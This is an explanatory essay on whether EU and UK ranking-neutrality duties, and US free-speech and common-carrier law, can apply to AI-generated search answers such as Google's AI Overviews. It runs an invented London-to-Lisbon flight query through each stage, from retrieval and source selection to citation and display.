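# Ranking neutrality rules and AI-generated search answers

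## How ranked results and generated answers choose their sources

A search engine answers a query with ranked results, an ordered list of links to web pages. The order matters a great deal to the people who run those pages, because users mostly click near the top and, in many countries, one company produces most of the lists. In the UK, Google receives more than 90% of general search queries, according to the *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025) by the competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Several legislators have responded with ranking neutrality duties, which are legal requirements not to favour or discriminate when ranking, or to explain how the ranking works. A common target is self-preferencing, where a search company gives its own shopping or travel service a better place than rivals' similar services.

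An answer engine replies to a query with text that a language model writes, usually from web pages it has just fetched. Google added one such feature, AI Overviews, to its results pages in 2024 and later introduced a separate AI Mode. ChatGPT search gives an answer containing links, with no ranked list. These answers draw on sources and name only some of them, but do not rank them. Whether duties that legislators wrote for ranked lists can apply to these answers, and how an outsider could check compliance, depends on how the engine produces them.

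### An invented example: London to Lisbon

Suppose a user asks for cheap flights from London to Lisbon. The engine turns the request into 5 searches, which find 50 pages. It passes 10 of them to a language model, which writes a short answer that cites 4: an airline, a fare-comparison site, a newspaper's travel page and a forum thread. A citation here is a visible link or named credit in or beside the answer. The company that runs the engine also sells flights, and it shows its own flight-booking unit, a box with dates, prices and a button, next to the answer.

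Of the 50 pages, 46 get no mention, although six of those were given to the model. The CMA uses "publisher" to mean anyone who makes content available on the web, including shops and comparison sites. The publisher of any of the 46 might reasonably ask why its page was left out, and the cause could lie at many points in the process.

### How a ranked list comes about

Long before a user enters a query, programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and download what they find. Google told the CMA that it also uses licensed data, feeds from websites, users' reviews and its own observations of places. Feeds can keep air fares much more current than crawling can, because fares change constantly. A search company could hold back a rival comparison site by crawling it less often. The rival's prices would then look out of date, while the company's own flight service showed live ones.

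The engine stores what it collects in an index, a database it can search in a fraction of a second. Google's index holds hundreds of billions of pages. Leaving a page out of the index is the most drastic way to hide it, because the page then cannot appear for any query. It is also the easiest to notice, because the owner can search for the page and not find it.

Scoring is harder to observe. When a query arrives, software estimates what the user wants, pulls matching pages from the index and scores each one on signals such as keyword relevance, freshness, ease of use and the behaviour of earlier users. According to the CMA's *Consultation* (2026) on fair ranking, Google ran over 800,000 tests on its search engine in 2023 and made more than 4,500 changes. A search engine can favour its own service at this stage without a rule that names anybody, by giving more weight to a signal on which that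 service does well. A policy with a legitimate purpose can also harm one business model much more than a similar one. A coupon company told the CMA it had lost more than 80% of its UK turnover to a Google spam policy on content that one firm places on another's website, which did not apply to stand-alone coupon sites.

The page layout comes last. Organic results, which an engine shows because it judged them relevant and not because someone paid, share the page with adverts and with "search features" such as maps, video strips and the flight-booking unit. A comparison site can rank first among the organic results for London to Lisbon and still appear a full screen below the box that sells the same tickets. Some publishers raised this concern about Google's Flights module with the CMA, and others suspected that Google favoured YouTube or retaliated after commercial disputes. The CMA had seen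 no direct evidence that individual ranking decisions were unfair, but it had not carried out a detailed assessment, such as an audit of the algorithms, so its finding is weak evidence either way.

### How an answer engine gets from query to text

A language model on its own would give poor travel advice. It writes by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from patterns in its training data, which stops at some date. Retraining takes weeks or months, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) explained in its remedies opinion in the monopoly case against Google. The usual solution is for the search engine to find pages first and pass some of them to the model along with the question, a step called retrieval or "grounding". The court's findings, which rest on testimony from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Apple, give one of the better public accounts of this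 process.

Retrieval starts with rewriting. Google calls its version "query fan-out": the model generates several related queries and runs them at the same time. Its own example is a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, for whom the system might also search for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. In the London to Lisbon case the five searches might be:

- cheapest airline London to Lisbon
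- London to Lisbon fares next month
- compare flights to Lisbon
- Stansted to Lisbon prices
- best time to book flights to Portugal

The third search brings in comparison sites, and the fifth mostly brings in newspapers and blogs. Without the third search, comparison sites largely disappear from the answer before any page is scored. A provider could drop that search on purpose, or add one that names its own booking service. Publishers have little room to respond, because under Google's guide for site owners, writing pages for every possible fan-out query breaches the company's spam policy if the main aim is to manipulate rankings or answers.

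The searches then run against an index. According to Google's guide, its AI features use the same core ranking systems as ordinary search. A page qualifies only if it is indexed, is eligible to appear with a snippet, and belongs to a site whose owner has not opted out. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google grounds its Gemini models with a separate technology, FastSearch, which is faster than full Search but retrieves fewer documents and produces lower-quality results. A fair ranked list may therefore do less to ensure a fair answer than it would if both relied on the same systems. An outsider can't easily tell how closely the pages behind a given AI Overview follow the list below it. Microsoft's Copilot relies heavily on Bing's ranking, even for the order of its citations. OpenAI was unhappy with the quality of outside search providers and built its own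 index. Google had declined its request for a grounding partnership.

The provider can also add material that its competitors don't get. Google's Gemini app receives parts of Search features, such as the Knowledge Graph (a database of facts), that other customers of the same grounding service do not receive. In the example, live fares from the provider's own flight service could enter at this point without competing against the 50 pages.

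The next step cuts the 50 pages to 10. In a senior Apple executive's simple description to the court, the system takes the first ten results and the model processes them all. Real systems may do something more elaborate, such as limiting each site to one page, preferring short passages or dropping slow pages. Each of these rules sounds harmless but puts some pages at a disadvantage. Google's guide describes retrieving pages and then reviewing "specific information" in them, but doesn't cover how many pages are kept or why. This is probably the most difficult step for anyone hoping to enforce equal treatment, because nothing on the screen shows that a page was dropped here, and its owner may still see it ranking well in the ordinary list.

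The model then writes the answer, relying heavily on the search results. A Microsoft witness told the court that generative AI products treat these results as fact. The provider can still tilt the text through the standing instructions it supplies with the pages and through the model's training. For example, an answer could accurately say that the cheapest fares are on one site and that some travellers also use another, but the first mention is worth much more to the site it names. Some tilt may be unintentional. The court noted that language models are reasonably accurate about things that occur often in their training data but do poorly on lesser-known ones, so an answer may well favour a famous airline over a small agency whose page has the same information.

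The links in a generated answer can include pages that contributed nothing to its text and omit pages that did. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, the company's models identify more supporting pages while generating an answer, so that Google can display a wider set of links. A provider could therefore easily favor a partner by linking to its pages, without changing the wording of the answer.

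Display also affects which sources users see. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, describe how in spring 2025 a desktop results page highlighted at most three sources beside an AI Overview and put the rest behind a button, while a phone might show none until the user tapped for more. Under that design, most users would not see the fourth source in the Lisbon example, say the forum thread. Google keeps revising the display. Budaraju (2026), in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, announced another round of changes to how links appear.

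Finally, the provider decides whether and where to show an answer. Google's head of search testified that an AI Overview appears when the company thinks it offers "high quality information and a net add to the page". According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Google does not publish the criteria, thresholds or topics behind that judgment. A provider could show answers on queries where rivals' pages do well and withhold them where its own do. It also chooses whether to put the text above or below the organic results, and whether to put its booking unit above the text.

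### What an answer does to clicks

Publishers care about this because visitors bring advertising income, subscriptions and bookings. The best evidence on what they could lose is a randomised experiment by the economists Agarwal and Sen (2026) in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and had them install a Chrome extension on their computers for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 396 people, Google worked as usual. For 374, the extension deleted any AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up. The rest were sent to AI Mode. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so they had little reason to behave differently because of the study.

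An AI Overview came up on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people with the overview hidden made 0.61 clicks to outside websites per search, while people who saw it made 0.38, or 38% fewer. The share of searches that ended with no outside click rose from 54% to 72%. When no overview was triggered, the two groups behaved almost identically (0.66 and 0.63 clicks), as one would expect if the overview caused the difference. Ad clicks and the number of searches did not change. In a later revision, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reported slightly different figures of 39.8% fewer organic clicks and 34.5% more searches without a click. People with the overviews hidden rated their searches no worse.

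Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, where hiding the overview raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. Hiding overviews lower on the page had no measurable effect. Google chose where each overview appeared, so differences in the types of query may explain part of this gap. Still, the result suggests that a duty covering only the choice of sources within an overview would miss much of the reason publishers lose visitors.

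Citations mostly do not seem to make up for the lost clicks. Agarwal and Sen wrote in a summary for the economics site ProMarket that links inside AI Overviews produced about 8% of all clicks in the experiment. According to an internal Google document in the court record, a page cited in an overview gets more clicks than it would have as an ordinary link for that query. Both can be true. If an overview takes clicks from the whole list, the few cited pages may do better than the other results while publishers as a group do worse.

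A revised version of the paper split the searches by type, as PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%* reports. Informational queries, 71% of the sample, showed a large effect. Transactional queries, where the user wants to buy or book something, made up 12% and showed no effect distinguishable from zero, though the estimate is noisy because there were so few. The request for cheap flights in the Lisbon example is strongly transactional. The experiment therefore gives the newspaper, whose page answers questions about when to book, better grounds for complaint than the comparison site. The comparison site's more pressing problem may be the booking unit. The sample was also limited to American searches on desktop computers in one browser, and results on phones could differ.

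An earlier observational study by Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found a similar pattern. They followed the browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025. Users clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the length and form of the query. Users clicked a source cited in the overview on 1% of visits to pages that had one. But the researchers collected the results pages in April, after the searches, so they had to infer whether a given user had seen an overview. Google rejected the findings, saying the study used a flawed method and a skewed set of queries. That objection is much weaker against an experiment that assigned users at random.

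Claims about the total damage need more caution. Up to 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a public website, according to an analysis by the research firm SparkToro cited in a UCLA Anderson Review article. The article also reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but AI Overviews arrived only in 2024, so they cannot account for all of that fall.

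In June 2026 Google began testing a control that lets publishers opt their sites out of its AI features. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, the company promised not to use that choice as a ranking signal elsewhere. Opting out removes a site from the generated answer, but the answer still appears at the top of the page.

### The legal instruments

Four laws or rules supply most of the duties in question. The EU's Digital Markets Act bans self-preferencing in rankings by gatekeepers, companies that the European Commission has designated as controlling an important gateway between businesses and users. The Digital Services Act deals mainly with online safety and transparency. The Platform-to-Business Regulation is the oldest of the four and the least certain to survive. The Commission proposed repealing it in November 2025 (*Commission Staff Working Document*, 2025),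 and the repeal was still only a proposal in May 2026 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The "digital omnibus" that EU legislators adopted on 8 July 2026 was a separate law on artificial intelligence (AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so the Platform-to-Business Regulation appears to be still in force. Its own duties are modest, but repealing it would also affect the Digital Markets Act, which borrows its definition of a search engine. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, sees this as a reason to renegotiate the Digital Markets Act first.

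The UK's Fair Ranking requirement is the only one of the four whose text mentions AI answers. It covers how Google ranks and presents organic results, including in what the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* calls "search generative AI features". When ranking, Google may not consider whether a publisher advertises with it, has another commercial arrangement with it, has opted out of its AI features or has exercised legal rights against it. New features are exempt for up to six months from the duty to treat Google's own services and rivals' alike. In its final decision, *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA said that the rule applies to both lists and AI features, despite their technical differences. The rule covers only Google's search products, so it excludes ChatGPT, which another company makes, and Google's Gemini assistant,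 which the CMA left out of the designation that the rule is based on. Google has until 17 December 2026 to comply, according to the CMA's two-page summary, *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026).

| Instrument | Date | Addressee | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act (EU) | Applies since May 2023; binds Google Search since March 2024 | Gatekeepers | Do not rank your own services above similar ones of others; rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions |
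| Digital Services Act (EU) | Applies in full since February 2024 | Online platforms, with extra duties for very large platforms and search engines | Platforms explain the main parameters of their recommender systems; very large services also offer an option without profiling |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation 2019/1150 (EU) | Applies since July 2020; repeal proposed November 2025 | Search engines, and platforms that connect businesses with consumers | Describe the main parameters that determine ranking and their relative importance |
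| Fair Ranking requirement (UK) | Imposed 17 June 2026; takes effect 17 December 2026 | Google | Rank organic results, including within AI features, on objective and non-discriminatory criteria; explain the ranking and give notice of material changes |

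## What search neutrality means and the case against requiring it

*Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) traces the "search neutrality" movement to one website's fall in Google's rankings. Adam and Shivaun Raff founded Foundem, a British price-comparison service, in 2005. On 26 June 2006 Google changed its search algorithm, and Foundem dropped from the top three results to positions in the 70s, although Yahoo and Microsoft still ranked it near the top. By 2009 the movement's supporters had defined search neutrality as the principle that a search engine should have no editorial policy except to rank by relevance.

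### Three meanings of neutrality

People who ask for neutrality may want a search company not to favour its own services, which is what the European Commission fined Google for in 2017 over Google Shopping. They may want it to ignore factors unrelated to the user's question, such as whether a publisher buys advertising or has sued the company. Or they may want results that take no point of view on the subject of the search. Members of the US Congress from both parties have accused Google of political favouritism, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replied that it delivers results in a neutral way.

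An answer can meet one of these demands and fail another. In the London to Lisbon example, suppose the provider sells no flights, but an engineer keeps the comparison site out of the ten pages that reach the model because the site once sued the provider. This is not self-preferencing, but the grudge still affects the answer. Payment can distort an answer in the same way. The Technium's *No Search Neutrality, Please* repeats a BusinessWeek report that the Chinese search engine Baidu demoted websites unless they bought advertisements.

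Suppose the provider does sell flights, holds no grudges and takes no payments. The engine gives a lot of weight to how fresh a price is, so the answer lists the provider's own service first because its fares are live. Freshness is a relevant consideration, but the provider has still favoured itself.

Another traveller asks whether to fly to Lisbon or take the train, and the answer recommends the train because of the carbon emissions. That answer has a point of view, although the provider runs no trains and nobody paid it. An answer that lists four fares and recommends none has no point of view, even if all four sellers paid to appear.

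The EU and UK instruments cover a company's own services and unequal or irrelevant criteria, but none expressly requires a search engine to have no point of view. This matters because the best-known argument against neutrality rules is much stronger against some of these demands than against others.

### The sceptics' argument

The law professor Grimmelmann (2010) collected eight meanings that advocates had given search neutrality in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* and rejected all of them as a basis for regulation. They range from equality, under which a search engine would not differentiate among websites at all, to transparency, under which it would disclose its algorithms.

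The case against requiring search neutrality starts from the observation that every ranking discriminates. Some page has to come first, and any page that moves up pushes another down. Users want search engines to discriminate. *Grimmelmann on "Search Neutrality"* (Goldman, 2011) quotes Grimmelmann's point that Google differentiates among sites and "that's why we use it". A publisher with a complaint therefore has to show that its page deserved a higher place, not just that another page ranked above it. To show this, it needs a baseline, which is where the page would have ranked if the engine had favoured nobody.

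Foundem's supporters pointed to its high rank on Yahoo. Grimmelmann replied that Yahoo had one opinion of the site and Google another, and asked, "Who is to say that Yahoo! was right and Google was wrong?" Comparing two engines' rankings can't show which engine made the mistake.

Nearly everyone names relevance as the baseline for neutrality, so the case against requiring neutrality depends on the claim that relevance has no neutral standard. Grimmelmann's reason is that an engine has to guess the intentions of very different users from a few words. Phillips-Brown argues for the claim more carefully. Relevance has several dimensions, including how closely a page sticks to the topic, how popular its subject is and how much information it contains. For the query "hurricane", one page might explain in detail how hurricanes form and then cover forest fires and Hurricane Hortense, which killed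 few people. Another might contain little about how hurricanes form but cover tornadoes and Hurricane Katrina. Each page is more relevant on some dimensions, and nothing in the idea of relevance determines how much each dimension should count. An engine therefore has to choose the weights for some reason other than relevance.

Phillips-Brown accepts that the user's purpose sometimes fixes the weights. But a child who types "hurricanes" out of curiosity has no particular purpose, and many searches are partly like that.

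Choosing at random would not help either. Suppose a newspaper can interview one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws lots among the six, a Republican gets the interview two times out of three. If it first draws lots between the parties, each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican has one in eight. Both methods are random, but the first is not neutral between parties and the second is not neutral among candidates. An engine that drew four of the 50 Lisbon pages at random would have the same problem, because it would mostly cite whichever kind of site had the most pages.

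The sceptics conclude that a neutrality duty has no content of its own. A regulator enforcing one would have to decide which results are good, and would then impose on users a standard they "wouldn't have chosen for themselves". The sceptics also expect practical harm. Grimmelmann (2011), in a summary under the same title, warned that spammers would love a uniform, fully transparent algorithm, and that poor websites would complain of neutrality violations whenever they lost to better ones. Goldman, another law professor, had already argued in *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism* that what critics call bias is a benefit that comes from engines shaping their results for their users.

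### Replies to the sceptics

The premises are mostly right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Even if no ranking is perfectly neutral, some may still be identifiable as corrupt. Phillips-Brown makes this point by distinguishing values that complement relevance from values that override it. Suppose two pages suit the Lisbon traveller about equally well, and the engine picks the one that is cheaper to process. The company's costs have complemented relevance, since something had to break the tie. If the engine instead ranks the better-scoring page lower because its owner won't advertise, the company's finances have overridden relevance. Overriding is avoidable, so a rule against it is meaningful. People can still object that a tie-breaker is unfair, but since some value must break ties, they have to argue about which one should.

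Phillips-Brown compares this to grading students on class participation. A lecturer who gives higher marks to the children of university donors does something wrong, even though honest lecturers would disagree about some marks.

Grimmelmann's later work uses a different baseline, the search company's own belief about what users want. *Speech Engines* (Grimmelmann, 2014) treats a search engine as an adviser to its user. No website has a right to the top place, because some users who search for "tomato" want tomato.com and others want tomato.org. But search companies constantly measure how satisfied users are, and a company that shows tomato.com while knowing that most users would prefer tomato.org deceives them. A regulator can therefore identify the deception without deciding which site is better.

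Such a duty of honesty fits well with the demand that engines ignore payment and grudges, but it helps less against self-preferencing, since a company may sincerely believe that its own service is the best one. The US Federal Trade Commission used similar reasoning when it dropped the search-bias part of its Google investigation in 2013. It accepted Google's promotion of its own maps and flights because it concluded that Google's main aim was to answer queries quickly and satisfy users better. Grimmelmann largely approved. A publisher that has lost most of its visitors might reply that the harm is the same whatever the motive.

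Even the 2010 chapter left more room for regulation than its conclusion suggests. According to *The Technium*, Grimmelmann thought it sensible to make search engines disclose commercial relationships that affect rankings, and said they should not be exempt from antitrust or other established law. He objected to treating these rules as a neutrality principle, which for a legislator is mostly an objection to the label.

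Two other scholars had made the case for regulation before that chapter appeared. In *Federal Search Commission?*, Bracha and Pasquale (2008) argued for some limits on search engines' ability to manipulate and structure their results. The abstract, which The Googlization of Everything's *SSRN-Federal Search Commission?* (2007) reprints, mentions the rules for cable networks, phone books and collectors of personal data as possible models. Bracha and Pasquale also explored a qualified form of transparency that would not help people who game the rankings, which meets part of the worry about spammers. In *Pasquale & Bracha on Regulating Search Engines*, Goldman complained most that they concentrated on one kind of misconduct, where a company deliberately and manually suppresses a particular site for illegitimate reasons. That is a fair criticism of the article as a general theory of search, but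 Goldman concedes a good deal in making it, because a law can define and forbid this kind of suppression.

A 2009 post on the law blog Balkinization predicted that Google would attribute Foundem's obscurity to entirely neutral ranking practices, and called the opacity of those practices "itself concerning". Trade secrecy protects the algorithm, so outsiders can neither confirm nor refute that explanation. Grimmelmann's question about who could say that Google was wrong could therefore be a reason to leave rankings unregulated, or a reason to let someone independent inspect the algorithm. The Balkinization post also noted that public interest groups had begun to hold internet carriers accountable but seemed reluctant to recognise the similar power of a dominant search engine.

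### How the argument changes for a generated answer

A ranked list treats pages unequally but still shows many of them. The Lisbon answer cites four pages and leaves out 46. No rule could sensibly require it to treat all 50 alike, because giving each page a sentence would turn the answer into a poor list. On this point the sceptics' case is clearly stronger for answers than for the lists they wrote about.

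A search engine that answers a question directly must also make choices that a list of results can leave to the user. If one airline charges £40 plus £30 for a bag and another charges £60 with the bag included, a list can show both pages and let the traveller choose. An engine answering "what is the cheapest flight?" has to assume whether the traveller is taking a bag, or explain why it matters. Phillips-Brown notes that the argument about lists also applies to engines that answer a query directly.

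Requiring a service to have no point of view works particularly badly for AI-generated answers. A claim and its denial are both relevant to whether the claim is true, so an engine that aimed only at relevance would rank both highly. In December 2016, Google's top result for a question about whether the Holocaust happened was a page from a neo-Nazi site denying it. Google defended the result as an assessment of relevance, but later stopped ranking the site for that question because its content was false. A list of results can at least show the denial alongside pages that refute it, but an answer engine has to write a reply, and the only acceptable reply is that the Holocaust happened. A general duty to have no point of view would make such a service useless, though a narrower duty, such as reporting real disagreement among experts, might be workable.

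The specific claims that make a generated answer partial also make it easier to check, so self-preferencing may sometimes be easier to prove in an answer than in a list. When a search engine puts its own flight service at the top of a list, it claims only that users will find the service relevant, which is very hard to disprove. If a generated answer states that the provider's service has the cheapest fare to Lisbon, anyone who finds a cheaper one at that moment has shown the statement to be false.

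The need to select sources also does not strengthen the sceptics' argument against rules on payment and retaliation. An answer engine has to leave out most of its sources, but it does not have to exclude any because their owners went to court.

Grimmelmann's honesty test is hard to apply to AI-generated answers mainly because it compares them with what the company believed, and there is less evidence of that belief. For ranked results, the company has a score for each page and a great many clicks. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people clicked much less when an AI Overview appeared, so clicks are weaker evidence of which source users wanted. The model that turns ten pages into four citations also does not need to score each page. A company could therefore drop a source for a bad reason without leaving much of a record.

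### The free-speech argument in the United States

American search companies have a separate defence in the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. This defence does not apply to the EU and UK instruments, but any American version of them would face it.

The First Amendment argument against requiring search neutrality begins with *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. The Court treated choosing what to print, and how prominently, as part of the newspaper's own expression. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms moderate what users post. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority treated content moderation as editorial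 discretion that the First Amendment protects, as Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) recounts.

The next step is to treat a search ranking as the same kind of choice. The leading case is *Search King v. Google* (2003), which Grimmelmann discusses at length. Search King alleged that Google had cut its PageRank, Google's score for estimating a page's importance, from 8 to 4 after learning that the two companies were competitors. Search King's traffic from Google and its business fell steeply. A federal court in Oklahoma ruled for Google. It agreed that rankings are "fundamentally subjective", saw "no conceivable way to prove" that one was false, and held that they were constitutionally protected opinions.

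In *Langdon v. Google* (2007), a Delaware case, Google compared itself to a newspaper exercising "subjective editorial discretion". In *Zhang v. Baidu.com* (2014), supporters of democracy in China accused Baidu of keeping their writing out of its results. A federal court in New York held that the First Amendment protected Baidu's choices.

On this argument, a neutrality duty would change the company's speech by making it rank pages in an order it didn't choose, and a law that does this has to survive a demanding test in court. A requirement to have no point of view would be the least likely to pass, because ordering a speaker to hold no opinions would directly control what the speaker says.

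If *Search King* was rightly decided, the free-speech argument also goes well beyond the sceptics' argument. The court protected the ranking even though Search King alleged what amounts to retaliation against a competitor, which is wrong under Phillips-Brown's distinction and could fail Grimmelmann's honesty test.

### Replies to the free-speech argument

Grimmelmann thinks the court in *Search King* confused two kinds of opinion. When a critic calls a novelist the worst of a generation, nobody can prove the critic wrong. He considers a search ranking closer to a weather forecast, because it predicts what users will find useful, and predictions can be bad or dishonest. The court reasoned that no ranking could be false because every engine's algorithm gives a different result. Grimmelmann replies that estimates can differ and still be wrong, as with guesses about how many jellybeans would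 fill a football stadium.

The legal standard would then come from *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), in which the Supreme Court held that labelling a statement an opinion does not by itself exempt it from libel law. A publisher suing over a ranking would have to prove that the ranking was false and that the company knew this or recklessly ignored it. A ranking would be false if it differed from the company's own view of what users wanted. This would be hard to prove, but a publisher could succeed against a company that demoted its site out of spite. Grimmelmann was writing about private lawsuits, and he saw a strong argument that legislation to protect users could go further.

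Bracha and Pasquale argue that the First Amendment should not cover search rankings, which they compare to air navigation charts. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen*, a chart wrongly showed that an airport in West Virginia had an instrument landing system, and a pilot who relied on it crashed, killing himself, his father and his son. The appeals court upheld a verdict that the chart was a defective product, and courts in cases of this kind generally don't discuss free speech at all. Grimmelmann argues more narrowly that the chart lost its protection because it was false, so the First Amendment would still protect an accurate one. Only Bracha and Pasquale's reading would leave a legislature more or less free to regulate honest rankings. A generated answer resembles the chart more than a list of links does, because people may act on it without opening another page.

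Competition law provides another reply, because it applies to speakers too. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court enforced antitrust law against a news agency whose rules helped member newspapers shut out their rivals. But the Court said the law would not compel the agency or its members to publish what their "reason" told them not to. The case therefore supports rules about contracts, data or access much more strongly than it supports an order to name a rival in an answer.

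In a footnote, the majority in *Moody* declined to consider feeds that an algorithm fills according to users' behaviour. Justice Barrett asked in a separate opinion what would follow if an algorithm simply gave each user whatever it predicted the user would like. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Davila (2026) refused on 5 August to block a California law, challenged by Meta, TikTok and YouTube, that restricts personalised feeds for children. Judge Davila found that the companies had not shown, at this stage, that their feeds were expressive, because relying on an algorithm's "number-crunching capabilities" was "not an expressive judgment". According to the law firm note Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, the order likened the feeds to "dumb pipes".

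Techdirt calls the ruling terrible and objects that courts have relied heavily on a question that Barrett asked but never answered. The ruling is preliminary, comes from one trial judge, and concerned feeds that rely on a user's history, whereas a search engine estimates which pages answer a question well. The reasoning might still apply to parts of an answer engine. Cutting 50 pages to 10 by a relevance score looks quite like the number-crunching that Davila described, but writing the text looks much less like it, particularly where the provider has instructed the model on what to say.

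### Ohio's attempt to make Google a common carrier

Ohio tried to avoid the problem by using an older body of law. A common carrier, such as a ferry or a railway, transports people or goods for anyone who asks and must not discriminate among customers. On 8 June 2021 the state asked a court to declare Google Search a common carrier, complaining that Google ranked the information that earned it the most money above the most useful information. Ohio lost at trial in August 2025 and lost its appeal on 8 June 2026.

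The trial judge found that Google does not carry anything for others. Goldman's *Google Search Isn't a "Common Carrier" (DUH)* excerpts the reasoning. If anyone transports information to the user, it is the internet provider, while Google compiles a new page for each query. Google also decides at every stage what users will see, so it does not treat pages indifferently. The judge did not rule on the First Amendment.

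The appeals court agreed and went further. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026), it held that Google's business is "curation and synthesis, not carriage", and that a results page is "Google's own expressive product". A carrier delivers what its customers give it, while Google creates what it delivers. The court also pointed out that common-carrier law was mostly about fair prices and Google charges its users nothing. Imposing carrier duties would trigger First Amendment scrutiny because it would force Google to carry or rank speech it would rather leave out.

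The ruling leaves more room for regulation than these passages suggest. The court was applying Ohio's common law, not a statute, and free speech was one of several reasons for its decision. It said that the state's concerns might support a compelling interest in "narrowly tailored legislation" to promote transparency or address demonstrable harms. A statute requiring Google to explain its rankings would therefore have a better chance in court than a judge-made duty of equal treatment.

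MediaPost's *Ohio Appeals Court Sides With Google In Battle Over Search Results* notes that the suit also predates Google's AI summaries. But at the April hearing, the presiding judge wondered whether a win for the state could open ChatGPT and Gemini to regulation too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ohio's Bid to Regulate Google Faces State Appeals Court Pushback* (2026). Much of the court's reasoning would apply more strongly to these chatbots, since "synthesis" describes a generated answer better than it describes a list of links.

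### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The free-speech defence of an answer engine assumes that text from a language model is speech in the constitutional sense. A federal judge in Florida declined to assume this in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She blamed his conversations with one of the app's chatbots. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Judge Anne Conway refused on 21 May 2025 and let claims including product liability and wrongful death go ahead.

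The judge wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that chatbot output is speech, leaving the question open. According to the Free Speech Center at MTSU, she also found that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot produced. This second finding could matter more for search, because a rule that protects readers from dishonest answers is easier to defend if the right belongs to them rather than to the company.

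Garcia argued that speech requires a person who means to communicate something. Her lawyers relied on a 1980s case about Blackie, a talking cat, in which an appeals court doubted that the cat had free-speech rights. The National Constitution Center quotes their complaint that the defendants "cannot have it both ways" by attributing speech to something that is not a person. The company called the comparison misplaced. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?*, lawyers for AI companies generally prefer to compare AI with video games, which courts have treated as protected expression.

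The ruling has many critics. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, faults the judge for "only a cursory analysis", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says the ruling is mistaken. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that the alternative to treating AI output as speech is to let the government decide which outputs an AI may give. This worry has some force for answer engines, because a regulator with power over the text of answers would have power over what many people read about politics. It has much less force against a ban on paid placement.

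The parties settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. The question has come up again in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. The widow of one victim says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. She argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Neither case involves an answer engine, and the differences may help search companies. A companion chatbot invents a character's lines, whereas a search answer reports what some pages say, and the provider has picked those pages by its own standards of quality. The human judgment that Garcia's lawyers said was missing is easier to find in a search answer, mostly in how the provider designs retrieval and instructs the model.

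### Liability for the provider's own words

A search provider that wins the free-speech argument may have to take responsibility for its results. In 2014 Grimmelmann described a choice between treating a search engine as a conduit and treating it as an editor. If it is a conduit for other people's speech, the law can require it to be neutral but should not blame it for what they say. If it is an editor, it can rank as it likes but must answer for its decisions. Google has described itself both ways. In 2006 its lawyer, defending it against a children's website, called its evaluation of sites "entirely subjective". In 2012, when Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, sued over suggested searches that linked her name with prostitution, Google said the suggestions resulted from "several objective factors".

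American law has largely let search companies have both an editor's freedom to rank results and a conduit's protection from liability. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by others. In *Richards v. Google*, a Virginia case of February 2026, a man who said that Google had suppressed his religious content lost partly on this ground. The court held that the ranking decisions he complained of fell "squarely within the protection of Section 230", according to Goldman in *Google Search Isn't a Common Carrier*.

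Generated text puts that combination at risk. Suppose a forum thread falsely says that the comparison site in the Lisbon example adds a hidden £25 fee. In a ranked list, Google only links to the thread, and whoever posted it made the false statement. In a generated answer, the model repeats the claim in its own text and cites the thread. The provider can say that it only summarised a source, but its own system wrote a new sentence. If the thread said only that some sites add fees and the model wrongly named this one, the provider's system is the only author of the false statement.

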